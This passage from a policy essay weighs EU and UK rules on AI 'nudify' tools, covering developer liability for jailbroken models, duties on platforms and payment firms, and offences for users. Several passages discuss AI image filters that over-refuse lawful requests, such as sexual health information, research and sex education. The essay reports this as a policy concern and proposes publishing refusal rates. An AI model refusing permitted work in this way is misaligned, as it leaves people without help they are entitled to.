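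The main objection to such duties is that they could punish people for what strangers do. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine European rights groups including Amnesty International and Access Now, opposes liability "simply because a general-purpose system can technically be jailbroken" or adapted by someone else. Jailbreaking means tricking a system into ignoring its safeguards. A developer who feared a large fine for every later modification might keep the model's weights private, and researchers and small companies would lose access to them.

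AlgorithmWatch's *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) supports the ban but argues that anyone who builds a new application on a model and removes its safeguards should be liable instead of the original developer. This protection would cover only developers who had taken reasonable precautions. The developers of the seven editors that undressed a figure on a plain request would find it hard to qualify.

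This is a fair division when the person who removes the safeguards is an identifiable company. It works less well when an anonymous user uploads an adapter and thousands of people download it, because then only the developer or the platform can be found. Holding the developer responsible might be convenient, but it would be unfair if the developer had done everything it reasonably could. Requiring the platform to remove the adapter seems better.

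EDRi and the legislators are closer on this point than the criticism suggests. The EU text doesn't make a provider liable just because a jailbreak is possible, and EDRi acknowledges that the text's distinctions are important in theory. The rights groups are worried about how authorities will apply them.

### How much is adequate?

Parliament's first version of the ban, from March 2026, exempted systems with "effective safety measures", according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final law requires "reasonable and adequate" measures. Developers can't tell from either phrase when their safeguards are sufficient. Seck and Maier warned during the negotiations that providers might interpret effectiveness differently.

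Markéta Gregorová, a Pirate Party MEP and one of the negotiators, told Soares that most providers already have such measures, so the cost to them "will be minimal". That is plausible for a large company with a hosted chatbot, but less so for small developers. If a proper safety evaluation cost €20,000, a large provider would hardly notice, but a student who had built an image editor as a hobby would probably not release it.

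Legislators left the standard open for a reason: a fixed list of filters would soon be out of date, and companies could install everything on it without checking whether it worked. A published test with a stated failure rate would give developers more certainty, and a regulator could update it without changing the law. Small developers could also share the cost if a public body ran the tests.

Vague duties can burden the authorities too. In the House of Lords, an amendment on AI-generated child abuse would have made providers assess the risks of their services and report any they found to Ofcom within 48 hours. The minister, Lord Hanson, objected that it would place "unmanageable and unnecessary operational burdens" on Ofcom and the National Crime Agency and duplicate the Online Safety Act. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records a supporter's reply that protecting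 children from abuse on this scale was those bodies' primary duty.

The supporter is right about the duty, but the minister's practical point still holds. Most of xAI's reports to NCMEC were useless because they lacked key information. A rule that produced thousands more reports like those could slow the investigation of useful ones. Requiring full assessments, but urgent reports only for serious risks, would avoid much of this problem.

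### Freedom of expression

Recital 14 of the EU regulation concedes that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but justifies this on the grounds that the ban protects other people's rights and is "closely tailored". It notes that the ban excludes, among other things, unrealistic and consensual images of adults, and that providers of general systems need only take reasonable measures.

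This is a good answer to the charge that the law itself forbids too much, but EDRi mainly fears how companies will respond. It says over-cautious filters could affect consensual sexual expression, sex workers, sexual health information, research and security testing, among other things. A provider can lawfully refuse requests involving any of these, and the limits in recital 14 do not prevent it. Seck and Maier likewise urged legislators to be realistic about the harm to lawful content.

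Legislators could make large providers publish how often they refuse lawful requests, or give users a way to challenge a refusal. Both measures would have drawbacks. A challenge, for example, might require a person to look at someone's private pictures. But regulators would then see when providers refuse lawful requests, whereas at present they have a reason to look only for unlawful requests that providers fulfill.

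Other critics think the ban covers too little. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence, told Soares about AI-generated images of Muslim women without their hijabs, which may violate a woman's privacy even though they show nothing sexual. The women's rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz objected that the ban requires victims to be identifiable, which makes it harder to enforce.

The law could cover the hijab images by requiring consent for any edit of a real person. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann propose roughly that, with exceptions for art and satire. But someone who brightens a holiday photo with 30 strangers in the background would need permission from all of them, unless the law made many more exceptions. The narrower EU definition leaves out some serious abuse, but it doesn't require consent for ordinary edits like this one.

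EDRi also objects that legislators put the ban into a package of unrelated changes, without adequately consulting the communities it affects, when the AI Act already had an annual procedure for adding prohibitions. It urged MEPs to reject the whole package. AlgorithmWatch signed that position two months after welcoming the ban, which is consistent, since the package also delayed other safeguards it wanted to keep. The European Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. Since MEPs voted on everything together, the result doesn't show how many had doubts about the ban.

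### The intermediary

Shultz and colleagues want the EU to "move regulation upstream" by imposing due-diligence duties on app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars. These companies would have to check who their customers are and what they sell, and act on warning signs before a victim complains. Existing EU rules rely on victims' reports, and their strictest duties apply only to very large platforms, although most of the sites in the audit of MEPs were small.

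The brief also recommends "failure to prevent" liability on the British model. Under British bribery law, a company commits an offence if someone acting on its behalf pays a bribe to benefit it, unless the company can show it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. By analogy, a payment firm would be liable if a nudify site took money through it, unless the firm had made reasonable checks, so it could no longer just wait for complaints.

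The analogy is imperfect because a company chooses and supervises the people who act for it, while a host may have millions of customers it has never spoken to. Legislators would have to extend the idea considerably and decide how much checking is reasonable for a customer who pays a few euros a month.

A narrower duty to verify advertisers might be easier to justify. Researchers working with the news site Indicator found thousands of Facebook advertisements for nudify apps in which the legally required details about who paid for the advertisement were false or impossible to verify. Yet Shultz reports that some advertisements aimed at Singapore and Taiwan seemed to carry genuine details. He thinks either that Meta was wilfully ignoring the purpose of the EU's disclosure rule or that the Asian rules are easier to enforce. He proposes that platforms accept only advertisers they have verified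 as real businesses in the countries they target. Such a rule would also affect honest foreign businesses with no local branch.

The usual objection is that private firms would over-block, as payment firms already have reason to do with lawful adult sellers. If a firm earns €100 a year from such a seller and a proper check costs €150, dropping her makes more financial sense than checking. A bigger fine for serving the wrong customer would make this worse, because it would not also penalise firms for dropping lawful ones.

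Legislators can reduce the danger by leaving less to the firm's judgement. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove every result for a domain once authorities have seized it. They found 47 records from one site still in Google's index more than a month after its seizure. Under such a rule, Google wouldn't have to decide whether the site was legal, because authorities had already seized it.

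The British government took a similar approach to company executives. Its announcement *New laws to crackdown on harmful pornography* proposed that senior executives could face prison or a fine if their platform ignored an Ofcom decision to remove someone's intimate images, unless they had a reasonable excuse. Ofcom would decide first, so an executive would have little reason to remove lawful pictures just in case. This approach is slower, because nothing happens until an authority has decided. A due-diligence duty could still be useful for suspected nudify sellers that no authority has examined yet, if the firm under that duty had to give reasons and hear an appeal.

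### The user

Some people think the existing law is enough if the authorities enforce it. *10 Nudify websites examined*, published by the Dutch organisation Offlimits in November 2025, quotes the justice minister's view that there was "no reason to review or tighten" Dutch law on deepfakes and online child abuse. Since July 2024, the law has defined these offences without naming a particular technology. It covers making, possessing and publishing sexual images of someone without consent. Offlimits and its partners had also concluded earlier in 2025 that the law gave a sufficient basis for action.

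Offlimits argues that operators should be responsible as well as users. It points out that operators generate the images and store them on their own servers, so they may count as producers of child pornography when the picture shows a child. Most of the sites it tested did not block pictures of minors. The test used AI-generated photos, including ones of girls who looked about 14 and 6. Offlimits also thinks the operators are breaking EU data protection and platform law.

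Offlimits could link three of the ten sites to companies, one registered in England, one registered in Germany and one based in China. The Chinese company's site refused to make nudes but put people in underwear. A registration can be a front, but it gives investigators a starting point, which supports the view that enforcement was the bigger problem. Three months later, Offlimits still joined the call for an explicit ban. An authority may find it easier to show that a site offers a banned service than to apply a general offence to a new kind of business.

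Laws aimed at users can also influence suppliers. After the British government announced in 2024 that it would criminalise the creation of sexual deepfakes, the largest site for them blocked British visitors and a nudify app then did the same, according to McGlynn's *New Criminal Offence to Create Deepfake Porn* (2024). The timing suggests that the announcement prompted these blocks before any offence existed. The announcement had no lasting effect on the market as a whole, since in April 2026 ISD could still open, from the UK, most of the nudify sites it examined.

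The evidence on deterrence conflicts. Shultz studied about 2,200 members of parliament in eight democracies and found, in preliminary results, that they were less likely to appear on deepfake sites in countries with explicit laws against this abuse. His audit of all 27 EU countries found no such difference. The studies covered different countries and websites, and neither can separate the effect of a law from other differences between countries.

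Police often can't identify who made an image, and a conviction doesn't remove the copies that others have saved. Many offenders are children. A German prosecutor can't charge a 13-year-old, because criminal responsibility there begins at 14, and prosecuting a 15-year-old may do less good than action by the school. The tick-box on a nudify site leaves teenage users with the legal risk while the operator takes the money.

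Semenzin thinks whoever makes an image should have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove its absence. This is reasonable for a company that sells such images and can keep records. It is more troubling in a criminal trial, especially a teenager's, because the prosecution normally has to prove guilt.

Defenders of user offences can reply that people also learn from the law what is wrong. Cui and colleagues want people to understand that making such an image is not "merely a virtual act". Frowe and Parry (2026), in *How to prevent consumption of non-consensual intimate images*, argue that government policy should also target the people who look at the images. Demand encourages some makers, but there are even more viewers than makers, and they are harder to identify. Education would probably reach more of them than prosecution.

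### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement would shrink if people knew how many offenders are casual. How much of the harm casual users cause also depends on whether one counts images or victims. Suppose that 900 casual users each make two images of one person, while 100 committed users each make 50 images of three people. If no two users target the same person, a ban on easy tools that stopped all the casual users and none of the others would prevent only 26% of the images but protect 75% of the victims.

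Surveys show that there are many victims, but they don't show who made the images. Kale and colleagues cite a Thorn survey in which one in 17 American teenagers said they had been victims of deepfake nudes. Heinz and Batista Cabanas report UNICEF's estimate of at least 1.2 million child victims in 11 countries in 2025. Asking victims whether they knew the person who made the images, and how that person made them, would help more than another total.

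Supporters of tool bans expect many users to give up when a tool is banned, while those who want duties on models expect them to switch to a general-purpose editor. Both could be right about different users. If most of those who switched chose hosted editors, safeguards there would be very valuable, but criminal law and the removal of adapters would matter more if they learned to run models at home.

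Gregorová and EDRi disagree about the burden of safeguards, but she means the burden on providers that already have filters, while EDRi means the burden on lawful users whom those filters would refuse. A safeguard can add almost no burden for a provider and still deprive a sex educator of a useful tool. Only providers have the records needed to measure how often this happens to lawful users.

### Which answers fit together

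Lawmakers can ban tools and also make users criminally liable. Recital 15 of the EU regulation allows prosecutions alongside the ban but requires countries to respect the rule against punishing someone twice for the same conduct. That rule matters if a fine under the AI Act is severe enough to count as criminal.

Combining the targets requires a clear statement of who is responsible for what. Ding and colleagues found that several American states criminalise the "creation" of AI-generated intimate images without making clear who in the supply chain counts as the creator. When a man uploads a colleague's photo to a nudify site that runs a downloaded model, he chose the victim, the operator ran the model and someone else trained it. The table shows one way to divide the responsibility:

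| Who | What they control | A duty that fits | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Whose photo to upload and what to request | Not making the image without consent | Prosecuting a child when the school could deal with it |
| Site operator | What the site offers | Not supplying the service | Banning a general editor that has good safeguards |
| Model developer | How to build and release the model | Reasonable safeguards before release | Liability for whatever strangers do to the model later |
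| Host or payment firm | Whether to keep serving the site | Acting on clear evidence or an official decision | Large fines with no appeal for customers it drops |

These duties can apply at the same time, and some support each other. If developers had to record, as far as they knew, which model a site uses, investigators could trace a weakness more easily. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann propose a simpler version, in which each app has to disclose the model behind it.

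Other combinations conflict. A legislature can't make developers liable for every later modification and also expect them to keep releasing open models. It also can't require proof of consent for every sexual image without creating records that could expose sex workers, as Seck and Maier warn. It could limit that requirement to services intended for such images, as the EU does, and let general image editors reject them. Fewer companies would then hold the records, but adults who wanted to edit nude pictures of themselves would have to trust a specialist service with their identity.
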